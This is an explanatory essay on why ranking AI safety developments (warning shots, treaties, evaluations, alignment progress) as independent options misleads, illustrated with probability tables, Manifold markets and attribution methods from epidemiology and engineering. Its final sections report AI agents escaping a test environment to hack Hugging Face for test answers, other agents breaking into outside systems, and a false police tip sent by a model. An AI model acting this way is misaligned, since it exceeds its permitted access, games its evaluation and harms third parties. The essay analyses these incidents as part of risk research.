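# Why ranking AI safety developments as independent options misleads

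## The four developments and what a ranking of them says

Many researchers think that AI systems more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. People who forecast that risk also ask what might remove it, and they often answer with a list of developments, ranked from most to least likely to do so. Four developments come up often.

A *warning shot* is a harm or near-harm caused by an AI system, short of catastrophe, that could change what people believe and do about the risk. An example would be an AI system that escaped from its developer's computers and did some damage before engineers shut it down. A *treaty* here means a binding agreement between states that limits or stops the development of the most capable AI. For instance, the United States and China might cap the computing power that any company may use to train a single model, and let inspectors check.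 *Evaluations* are tests of what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, such as an outside laboratory's check on whether a new model could carry out AI research without human help. *Alignment progress* means technical advances that make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, such as a training method that keeps a model from deceiving its users even when deception would earn it a better score.

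All four developments bear on whether there is a *safe outcome* (S in formulas), in which humanity avoids catastrophe from AI. A *standalone ranking* of the four gives each development one number or one place, whatever happens with the others.

### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures and marks which ones contain a warning shot and which contain a treaty.

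| | Treaty | No treaty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| No warning shot | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The totals give the *marginal probabilities*, the probability of each event with nothing assumed about the other: 0.40 for a warning shot (W) and 0.20 for a treaty (T). The four inner cells are the *joint distribution*, the probability of every combination of the events occurring or not. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another occurs:

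P(T|W) = P(T and W) / P(W) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40

Without a warning shot the figure is 4 in 60, or about 0.07. Two events are *independent* if learning about one leaves the probability of the other where it was, so that P(T|W) = P(T). An equivalent test is whether the joint probability equals the product of the marginals. In the table the product is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 and the joint probability is 0.16, so the forecaster does not think the two events independent. (None of this arithmetic settles what causes what. P(W|T) is 0.80, double the marginal probability of a warning shot, and nobody supposes that signing a treaty brings about the accident that came before it.)

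A standalone ranking of these two events keeps the totals but omits the inner cells, which can differ widely for the same totals. All 20 treaties could fall in futures with a warning shot, which would make P(T|W) 0.50, or none of them could, which would make it zero. Both cases produce the same list, "warning shot 40%, treaty 20%". Four developments can happen or not happen in sixteen combinations. Since the probabilities of these combinations must sum to 1, a forecaster has to supply fifteen numbers to fix them all, but a list of marginal probabilities has only four. Only someone who thinks the developments are independent can calculate all sixteen probabilities from those four by multiplying.

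Events are *mutually exclusive* if no two of them can happen together. Such events are about as dependent as events can be, because once one occurs, the probability of each of the others drops to zero. They are easily confused with independent events because people call both "separate". Independence requires P(A and B) to equal P(A) × P(B), while exclusivity makes P(A and B) zero, so two events can be both only if at least one of them has probability zero.

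### A market in which the answers compete

Manifold is a website where people bet play money, called mana, on questions that any user can write. A winning share pays one mana, so a price of 0.19 mana implies a probability of 19%. The writer of a multiple-choice question chooses whether the answers' probabilities must sum to 100% or are "independent". The "independent" setting lets traders price each answer separately and lets several come true, but the answers may still be related. Metaculus, another forecasting platform, also offers multiple-choice questions whose probabilities must sum to 100%, on the grounds that this keeps forecasts logically consistent. It does so in one respect, but whether the options really exclude one another depends on how they are worded.

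Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, used the sum-to-100% format to ask how things might go well instead. In his Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on the reason things went well after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An outcome counts as okay only if the future contains at least 20% of the value that the best attainable future would have had, and people alive now don't suffer death or any other awful fate. A future in which humanity survived but got very little of that value would therefore fail, though it might well count as a safe outcome in the sense above.

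Yudkowsky wrote fifteen lettered answers, A to O. In several, alignment is easier than he expects, because training an AI on human data and rewarding it for kindness simply works or because AI systems do the alignment research for their makers. In others, the technology advances slowly enough for people to learn from their mistakes, or a new and more controllable kind of AI overtakes the present one. Some rely on coordination, either for a worldwide halt until people find another way out, such as enhancing human intelligence, or for a delay that allows time for a desperate alignment effort. Stranger answers include a collapse of civilisation followed by a wiser successor. Another covers anything wonderful that the rest leave out.

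All the prices are conditional on an okay outcome. On 23 February 2026, when 593 people had traded, the worldwide halt stood at 3%. Traders therefore credited the halt with 3% of the futures that go well, which leaves open how likely a halt is. The prices also have to add up to 100%, so each depends on the others. Slow technical progress stood at 18% that day and "something just works" at 19%. If news had ruled out slow progress, "something just works" would have had to rise to 19/82, about 23%, even if nobody had learned anything about AI training.

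The order is not very reliable, judging by its history. One answer, in which an unalignable AI turns out by luck to want a universe full of cheerful beings, stood at 1.5% on Manifold on 24 November 2025. Three weeks later it led the market at 33%, and by late February it was back at 1.3%. The worldwide halt stood at 7% at some point between July and November 2025, when 559 people had traded, and then fell to about 1%. One trader remarked that the prices were very easy to move. Another complained that the dead cannot collect their winnings, but this matters less than it seems to, since every answer pays only in futures that went well. The long wait is probably the worse problem, because a trader who spots a mistake has to tie up mana for years to profit from correcting it.

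The rules on betting against an answer, or *shorting* it, may also have mattered. At first, a trader who thought an answer was overpriced could only buy all the others. Manifold also hosts a duplicate of the question that allows shorting, and in December 2025 its order was quite different, with the new kind of AI first at 20%. But only 13 people had traded there, so the difference may be due more to who traded than to the rule. By November 2025, traders could short answers in the original too.

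| Reason for the okay outcome (prices in %) | July–Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 15 Dec 2025 | 23 Feb 2026 | Duplicate with shorting, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for kindness just works | 17 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 4 |
| Progress is slow and gradual | 8 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Ordinary alignment work is enough | 15 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| AI does the alignment research | 13 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| A more alignable kind of AI wins | 9 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
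| Delay plus a huge alignment effort | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Worldwide halt | 7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Unalignable AI has benign goals | 3 | 1.5 | 33 | 1.3 | 4 |

Yudkowsky warned readers of his own list that people tend to give an outcome more total probability when it is split into many subcategories and its rival is left whole. He can invent fifteen stories in which things turn out okay, and a reader then has fifteen chances to overrate one of them without seeing the ways each could fail. One answer in the market is a joke about this practice, in which someone breaks the okay outcomes into enough categories that "Reality is very impressed" and gives them more probability. This cannot be the reason things turn out okay, yet the answer traded at 3% in the July–November copy. On 24 November 2025 it stood at 1.3%, a little above the answer for a worldwide halt. Differences among the low-probability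 answers are evidently mostly noise.

His warning is about the total for good outcomes, which is fixed at 100% in this market. But the same bias could affect how that total is divided among the answers. At least three separate answers involve alignment being easy, and this split may raise their combined share at the expense of coordination.

A deeper difficulty is that the answers overlap. In one, early AI applications make civilisation so much saner that humanity solves alignment or slows down, and Yudkowsky marks this answer as not strictly exclusive of the rest. If that sanity produced a long delay, and the delay gave researchers time to solve alignment, at least two answers would describe what happened. Manifold lets the person who settles a multiple-choice market divide the winnings among several answers, so the market can still be settled. But the prices are harder to interpret, because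 a price might reflect an answer's chance of being the reason or its expected share of the credit.

A version with user-written answers shows the overlap more plainly. In July 2025 its leading entries on Manifold were promotion and jokes, with a "truth economy" (15%) followed by Yudkowsky finally listening to the trader who advocates it (14%). Lower entries included humanity coordinating to prevent potentially unsafe AI (6%), a permanent global moratorium (1.9%), and a story in which an AI attempts a takeover and fails, and the panic leads the world to unite against any further AI development (1.2%). That last story is a warning shot followed by something like a treaty. If it came true, humanity would also have coordinated, and quite possibly imposed a moratorium, so one chain of events could satisfy all three answers even though they are ranked separately.

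Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, found the original options "partly overlapping" and sorted them under tags that several scenarios can share. Traders bet on those tags in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, where more than one tag can be true. In May 2026, "Brakes hit", meaning that something slows AI down, ranked first at 52%, followed by "Huge alignment effort" at 49%. The thirteen tags summed to 410%. Some tags depend on each other. For example, if "Major capability limit in AI" (20%) is true, then "Capability limit in AI" (40%) must be true as well.

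Only 25 people had traded the tags, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but the change of order is easy to explain. The one-winner format splits the probability of slowing down among several stories and credits some of it to whatever else those stories contain. The tag counts every story in which slowing down plays a part. A forecaster could therefore consistently rank slowing down near the bottom of the first list and at the top of the second.

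The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also divide humanity's prospects into a small set of survival stories. Other lists gather measures that could all go ahead together, instead of dividing up the possibilities.

### A list of measures that could all happen

Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026) sets out eleven priorities of this sort. Todd co-founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and writes for people deciding what to work on. He wants to avoid plans that depend on winning a contested argument, such as whether to pause AI indefinitely or race China. So he looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, on many views, and then asks which receive the least attention relative to their upside.

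The ranking covers all four developments. Research on alignment comes first, together with research on control (ways to notice and block bad behaviour by a system that turns out to be misaligned). Third-party testing is second. Preparation for an international slowdown is fourth, and the fifth priority includes a "grand bargain", a treaty under which countries share the benefits of AI and agree not to rush ahead of one another. A warning shot isn't ranked separately, which is reasonable because nobody should be working to produce one. It appears under the slowdown, where Todd suggests that an escaped AI could push governments into acting.

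Todd claims that the measures, numbered 1 to 11, could "collectively" raise humanity's chances a great deal. He says that no single measure guarantees success, and the numbers are not likelihoods. Several of the measures would make little sense alone. He values a slowdown largely because it gives people time for everything else on the list. The ninth priority is to prepare AI systems to help with the other priorities. He describes the tenth, which covers public awareness and training, as a multiplier on the rest, so its value depends on theirs and cannot be ranked separately.

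Todd's filter is limited because it tests measures one at a time for whether they help on many views, and a measure that fails alone can pass when combined with another. Methods for verifying a pause do almost nothing while no government wants one. Todd still recommends preparing them, because he expects political will to grow as AI becomes more powerful and less popular, and he wants a workable plan to exist when it does. His judgement is about verification and political will together, so a rank for either one would not capture it.

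The items on each list affect one another, whether people have to pick one story, like Yudkowsky's traders, or can pursue every item at once, like Todd's readers. A warning shot may change the odds of a treaty, and a treaty may change how much time alignment researchers get, so it is unclear what an item's place on the list means.

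## What it means for a development to be likely to remove the risk

A forecaster who calls a treaty "likely to remove the risk" could mean any of four things. For a development X they are:

- X will probably happen: P(X).
- Humanity will probably be safe if X happens: P(S|X).
- The future will probably contain both X and a safe outcome: P(X and S), which equals P(X) × P(S|X).
- X makes a safe outcome much more likely than it would otherwise be: P(S|X) − P(S|not X), the *gain* from X.

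P(X), the chance that a development happens, can be very different from P(S|X), the chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026 with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance of something like this plan happening at 5–20%. If it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, so the chance of avoiding one would be about 85%. The plan would therefore rank low on a list ordered by P(X) and very high on one ordered by P(S|X). Multiplying the two gives a 4–17% chance that the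 plan happens and humanity avoids catastrophe.

The scenario is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and a recommendation depends on how much the deal would raise the chance of a safe outcome. Estimating that gain also requires the chance of a safe outcome without the deal. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues, which suggests that the gain is large. But futures without the deal also include ones in which the United States slows down alone, for example, so the chance of disaster in a race isn't enough to estimate the chance of a safe outcome without the deal.

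The gain is also the closest of the four to what people mean when they say something would *make* humanity safer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the central idea of probabilistic theories of causation is that causes change the probabilities of their effects. Inferring a cause from a difference in probability is less safe, because a third factor can make two things occur together when neither causes the other.

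### One invented model, several orders

The model below uses invented numbers. They illustrate how the four readings come apart and estimate nothing about the real world.

Let W be a warning shot, E evaluations good enough to detect dangerous systems reliably, T a treaty, and A alignment success, meaning enough alignment progress that the most capable systems do what their developers intend. W has probability 0.4 and E has probability 0.5, and the two are independent. The rest depends on what came before:

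- T has probability 0.5 if both W and E happen, 0.1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. (Governments might want both a reason to act and a way to check on one another.)
- A has probability 0.6 with a treaty, which gives researchers more time, and 0.3 without one.
- S has probability 0.9 with alignment success, 0.5 with a treaty but no alignment success, and 0.1 with neither.

W and E both happen in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of futures, exactly one of them happens in 0.5, and neither does in 0.3. The other totals follow:

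P(T) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.15

P(A) = 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.345

P(S|T) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

P(S|not T) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(S) = 0.15 × 0.74 + 0.85 × 0.34 = 0.40

Warning shots and evaluations affect safety only through the treaty. After a warning shot, the probability of a treaty is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, so P(S|W) = 0.30 × 0.74 + 0.70 × 0.34 = 0.46. With good evaluations, the probability of a treaty is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the same calculation gives P(S|E) = 0.444.

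| | Chance that it happens | Chance of safety if it happens | Chance of both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (W) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.184 | 0.10 |
| Good evaluations (E) | 0.50 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.088 |
| Treaty (T) | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.111 | 0.40 |
| Alignment success (A) | 0.345 | 0.90 | 0.311 | 0.76 |

Ordered by the chance that they happen, the developments run E, W, A, T. By the chance of safety if they happen, the order is A, T, W, E, so evaluations drop from first place to last. By the chance of both it is A, E, W, T. Someone who believed every number in this model could honestly put the treaty second or last. (A little of alignment's gain really belongs to the treaty, because treaties are rarer in the futures where alignment fails.)

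Ranking the developments by gain happens to give the same order here as ranking them by P(S|X), but the two orders can differ. Suppose that lasting peace between the United States and China has a probability of 0.90, and that the chance of a safe outcome is 0.43 with peace and 0.13 without it. These figures match the model's overall P(S), since 0.90 × 0.43 + 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.40. Peace would then rank last of the five developments by P(S|X), just below evaluations, yet its gain would be 0.30, three times that of a warning shot. When an event is very likely, most futures already include it, so P(S|X) can't be far above the overall P(S), however much the event matters.

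For someone choosing what to work on, the gain is the most useful of the four, together with an estimate of how far the work could move P(X). If a campaign raised the chance of a treaty from 0.15 to 0.20, it would add 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 to the chance of a safe outcome. Researchers working on evaluations would have to raise the chance of good ones from 0.50 to about 0.73 to add as much. That might still be easier, but it can't be determined from any of the columns.

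### Why the shares add up to 207%

Dividing the chance of getting both a development and a safe outcome by P(S) gives the share of safe outcomes that include that development. Alignment success occurs in 77.6% of safe outcomes, good evaluations in 55.5%, a warning shot in 46% and a treaty in 27.8%. These shares sum to 207% because some safe outcomes include more than one development.

There is no mistake in the sum, because one future can contain several developments. Of 10,000 futures in this model, 4,000 end safely, and they divide like this:

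| Developments present | Safe futures |
|---|---|
| All four | 540 |
| Three | 740 |
| Two | 1,385 |
| One | 1,125 |
| None | 210 |

A future with all four developments counts once towards each of the four shares. A safe future contains 2.07 developments on average, so the shares add up to 207%.

The shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), Rothman and Greenland show this with invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. Some cases needed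 both causes, so they count towards both shares. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such shares "has no upper limit".

They also describe a mistake people have made with these shares. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. Their objection assumes that each case has only one cause. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by reasoning that alignment success is present in 77.6% of safe outcomes and so leaves at most 22.4% for treaties, but in the model the treaty's share is 27.8%.

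Real data can also produce totals above 100%. The 2017 Global Burden of Disease study attributed deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking (39.1%), alcohol (31.8%), a diet low in fruit (19.0%), high body mass (18.6%) and chewing tobacco (7.3%), which adds up to 115.8%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* reapportions the same deaths so that the shares sum to 100%. It attributes 41.9% to the five factors acting separately, about 33% to their combinations, and the remaining quarter to other causes. This total is easier to interpret, but only because the combinations have their own entries, which a list of just the five factors has no place for.

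*Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out that the shares attributed to different causes can total more than 100% even when the causes don't strengthen one another. The same is true of the shares of safe outcomes. If the four developments kept their probabilities but were independent of one another and had no effect on safety, their shares would still sum to 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.345, or about 140%.

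The shares of safe outcomes are also a looser measure than the epidemiologists' shares, because they include futures that would have gone well without the development. A warning shot occurs in 46% of safe outcomes, but ruling out warning shots would lower P(S) only from 0.40 to 0.36, a drop of one tenth. Even this stricter measure counts some futures twice when the drops for different developments are added. Ruling out warning shots lowers P(S) by 0.04 and ruling out good evaluations lowers it by 0.044, a total of 0.084, but ruling out both together lowers it by only 0.06.

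### Developments that need each other

With neither a warning shot nor good evaluations, the chance of a safe outcome in the model is 0.34. With either one alone it is 0.38, and with both it is 0.54. So each adds 0.04 by itself and 0.16 when the other is already present. Developments like these, each of which adds more to safety when the other is present, are *complements*. (Substitutes work the other way round: in this model a treaty adds nothing to safety once alignment has succeeded.)

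A gain that depends in this way on a stated set of other developments is a *conditional gain*. Each gain in the table is an average of conditional gains, weighted by how likely the other development is. Good evaluations are present half the time, so the gain from a warning shot is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.10. A warning shot happens only 40% of the time, so the gain from good evaluations is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.088. The warning shot ranks higher only because good evaluations are more likely than a warning shot. Swapping the two probabilities would reverse the ranking, even though each development would contribute to a treaty in the same way as before. If good evaluations became 90% likely, the gain from a warning shot would rise to about 0.15 without any change in warning shots.

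Rothman and Greenland make the same point about disease, where a cause's strength depends on how common its complementary causes are in the population. Their example is yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one develop the trait and concludes that it is genetic. His neighbour keeps only that strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both farmers have observed correctly, and there is no sensible way to divide the causation between genes and corn. Similarly, a forecaster who takes good evaluations for granted will credit a future treaty to the accident that frightened governments, while one who expects accidents anyway will credit it to the evaluations.

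Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, criticises a common measure of impact, which is the value of the world with an agent minus its value without that agent. In a future that has both a warning shot and good evaluations, this measure credits each with 0.16, for a total of 0.32, although the two together raised the chance of safety by only 0.20. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which they could arrive. Here each adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes second, so each gets 0.10 and the total is 0.20. But the Shapley value is better for dividing credit than for choosing what to do. If a laboratory builds good evaluations and no warning shot comes, the chance of a safe outcome rises by 0.04, even though the evaluations' Shapley value is 0.10.

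Yudkowsky's pessimism has a similar structure, on a larger scale. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* explains his view that humanity is at the bad end of a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom. On this view, the response to the risk is inadequate in so many ways that fixing one of them does little good. The chance of survival on such a curve is P = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x stands for how well humanity is doing overall. If x starts at −6 and each development adds 2, the chance goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, then to 12% and then to 50%. The third development adds 38 percentage points and the first less than two, even though they are equally good and could have come in any order. A fourth adds another 38 points, which brings the chance to 88%, but a fifth adds only about 10 because the curve flattens again near the top. Whether two developments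 are complements can therefore depend on how much danger humanity is already in, and people disagree widely about that.

Forecasters can deal with some of this by stating the background. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

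If AI has that ability, the safeguards together remove about 0.85 percentage points of risk, but they could remove at most 0.3 points from the 0.3% baseline. A single number for "how much safeguards help" would hide this difference. These figures don't show how much each safeguard contributes, and subtracting one median from another may not give the reduction a typical expert had in mind.

### More than one way to measure a difference

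Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants also have several measures for ranking components by importance. According to *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021), they must choose a measure and decide how finely to define events before they calculate anything. How finely an event is defined matters for treaties too. Kokotajlo's 85% is for a demanding deal with inspections and published research, and a vaguer agreement would presumably protect people less.

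Engineers choose among measures that include *risk achievement worth*, how much the risk would rise if a component were sure to fail, and *risk reduction worth*, how much it would fall if the component never failed. Applying the same two questions to the invented model ranks warning shots and evaluations in opposite orders. Making a warning shot certain would raise P(S) from 0.40 to 0.46, while making good evaluations certain would raise it only to 0.444. But ruling out a warning shot would lower P(S) to 0.36, while ruling out good evaluations would lower it slightly further, to 0.356, because forecasters already consider good evaluations more likely.

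Such reversals are common in reliability engineering. The gain corresponds to *Birnbaum importance*, which is the chance that a system works if a given component works minus the chance that the system works if that component fails. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) compares this with *covariance importance*, which measures how closely the states of the component and the system vary together. In an example where a system works if at least two of its three components work, the two measures tend to rank the components in opposite orders.

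In *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2016) argues that no single measure of a cause's strength can satisfy every natural requirement. He also shows that plausible conditions lead to the philosopher Ellery Eells's difference measure, which is essentially the gain. The gain is therefore a defensible choice, but a forecaster who ranks developments by it still has to say so.

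### Counting every future once

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne avoid double counting in another way. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. To calculate the overall chance of survival, they estimate how likely each layer is to succeed if all the earlier ones have failed. A future in which two layers would have held then counts only once, under the earlier one.

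This method gives the correct total, but the number for each layer depends on the order in which the layers are considered. In the invented model, alignment succeeds with probability 0.345 overall and 0.30 if there is no treaty. If alignment is considered first instead, its probability is 0.345, and the treaty's drops from 0.15 to 0.06/0.655, or about 0.09. Cappelen and colleagues recognise that survival depends on whether the "holes" in the layers are independent, as well as on how reliable each layer is. Their numbers are useful for calculating the total chance of survival, but it would be a mistake to read them as a ranking of the layers.

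Ignoring dependence can cause a large error even with four developments. Assuming independence and multiplying the marginal probabilities gives a chance of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.345, or about 0.010, that all four happen. In the model, the chance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, nearly six times as high. Two links account for the whole difference. A treaty makes alignment success 1.7 times as likely as it is overall (0.6 against 0.345), and a warning shot together with good evaluations makes a treaty 3.3 times as likely (0.5 against 0.15).

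## How a warning shot can make a treaty more likely

The invented model assumes that the chance of a treaty is 0.30 after a warning shot and 0.05 without one. A real accident could lead to a treaty only through several steps, and the process could stop at any of them.

### From an incident to an agreement

Someone first has to notice the incident and make it public. People then have to blame it on AI, and they have to react by wanting slower or more limited AI, when they might instead want more AI to defend themselves with. Finally, governments need a policy that they can agree on while the public still cares. The chance that a warning shot leads to a treaty in this way is

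P(noticed) × P(blamed on AI) × P(demand for restraint) × P(governments agree)

where each probability assumes that a warning shot has happened and that the earlier steps have succeeded. If every step has a 70% chance, a treaty follows 24% of the time. If demand for restraint has only a 20% chance and the rest stay at 70%, the figure is 7%. So one weak step can make a treaty unlikely, however shocking the incident was.

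Some features of an incident make these steps easier. It has to happen early enough for governments to act. It gets more attention if the harm is sudden and easy to picture, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in the United States is much better known because the operator shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol, even though the attack never reached the pipeline's control systems. An incident changes more minds if people didn't expect it. AI's part in it also has to be hard to deny, which matters more politically than whether AI was really at fault.

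Some advocates of halting AI development think it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. Their reasons depend on the kind of incident.

If someone used AI to start a pandemic, people would be terrified, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had helped design a pathogen would be even harder. The culprit could have spread the work over several accounts, and the company running the chatbot might have deleted the records or prefer to hide them. Governments would also want AI's help in fighting the disease. They might have little time for AI policy during the emergency, while AI companies carried on much as before.

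Military uses of AI have different problems as warning shots. Armies keep much of their work secret, armed drones and robots have arrived gradually, and a general who sees a rival win with AI will want it too. Footage of an armed robot confronting a crowd in a rich democracy might shock people, but they could easily blame the police or the robot's manufacturer rather than the companies that train the most capable models.

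Evidence of AI's role is easier to find in cyberattacks on power or water supplies, because AI agents often work faster than any human hacker could. But people have expected such attacks for years, and the obvious remedy is to give defenders better AI. People would probably demand limits on AI itself only if attacks kept succeeding despite those better defenses.

These doubts apply to single incidents. Given enough time, several incidents, with campaigns and imperfect laws in between, might do more to bring about a treaty than any one of them would alone. Advocates of a treaty can also prepare for a crisis, when governments tend to adopt whatever is ready and looks easy. The early work on verification that Todd recommends could therefore raise P(T|W) without making an accident any more likely.

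### How large an accident would have to be

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways humanity might come to ban research into more powerful AI: accidents, careful reflection, and persuasion by AI systems themselves. A ban is difficult because people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, companies and governments want its benefits, and each competitor expects the others to carry on. An accident could convince the doubters. It could also help competitors coordinate by drawing everyone's attention to the same option, such as a ban on the capability that caused the harm. It would do less to reduce the appeal of AI's benefits, and that appeal will probably grow as people build the technology into their work and private lives.

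Small accidents are likely but rarely persuade anyone to ban a technology, while large ones are more persuasive and less likely. The numbers below, which are again invented, are for futures grouped by their largest AI accident. The remaining 10% of futures have no AI accident.

| Largest accident | Chance that it happens | Chance of a treaty after it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
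| Medium | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

Medium accidents produce more than half of the treaties here, although a large accident is three times as likely as a medium one to lead to a treaty. P(T|W) depends heavily on which accidents count as warning shots. If all of them do, it is 0.092/0.90, or about 10%. If only medium and large ones do, it is 27%, and if only large ones do, it is 60%. Forecasters who agree on every number in the table could therefore still give very different probabilities that a warning shot would lead to a treaty, because they define "warning shot" differently.

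Size isn't the only thing that matters. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI must clearly have caused the accident, and that developers mustn't be able to prevent a repeat with a small change to the system. People will always be tempted to put an accident down to human error or to a flaw that engineers can remove. On the other hand, a near-accident might be enough if people came to believe that disaster had been very close. (This also means that better accident prevention may forestall a ban.)

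Accidents have ended or slowed some technologies, but others have survived much greater harm. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear reactors much harder to build. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and nobody has banned either cars or polluting machines in general. The number of deaths can't explain this difference, since nobody was injured at Three Mile Island. It probably depends partly on how sudden the harm is and partly on how hard the technology is to give up. Aeroplanes were already becoming a better way to cross an ocean when the Hindenburg burned, whereas most drivers have no good alternative to a car. AI is more like the car in this respect, because so many people and companies already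 depend on it.

The successful cases are also weaker precedents for a treaty than they look. Countries gave up airships without any agreement between rival states, and those that turned against nuclear power could do so on their own. Within five months of Chernobyl, states did agree on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, but it requires them to warn one another about accidents and doesn't limit nuclear power. Cappelen and colleagues also worry that none of these lessons has lasted anywhere near the thousands of years for which they want humanity to survive. A shorter ban could still help if researchers used the time to make progress on alignment.

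### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nobody died, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, but the attack counts as a warning shot because it did real harm.

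The public learned of the intrusion quickly because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it and reported it on 16 July. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. AP's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) shows that other incidents took much longer to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test | May | 18 September |
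| Agents of uncertain origin tried to hack Canada's national library and archive | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | 16 July |
| Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip about a murder to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October |

At least three incidents came before the attack on Hugging Face, but none could influence public opinion at the time because the public hadn't heard of them. Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper asked about it. A forecaster estimating how often incidents lead to policy therefore has to decide whether to count those that stayed hidden for months.

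People disagreed about who was to blame for the attack. AI's involvement was never in much doubt, since Hugging Face said an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack from beginning to end. But OpenAI had told the system to act like a hacker and weakened its safeguards for the test, and a flaw in the test environment gave it internet access. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, objected that talk of AI "going rogue" let OpenAI blame its model for the company's own mistake. AP reports that other critics also attribute many of the year's incidents to security lapses. If they are right, the natural remedy is a better test environment, and such an easy fix makes a ban less likely.

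The shock was also uneven. InfoCity's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний просят власти США замедлить развитие отрасли* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, and that he was a little surprised many others hadn't reacted the same way. His remark is direct evidence that the attack affected someone with the power to slow AI down, but also that many others found it less frightening than he did.

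### What people asked for afterwards

The response most clearly linked to the attack was a call for more AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion, the safeguards on American companies' models got in the way, so it had to use Chinese models. Platformer reports that frustration over this led to the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations promised to develop and share AI tools for defence. The organisers' complaint was about something that happened during the attack, so it is hard to see the alliance forming in the same way without the attack.

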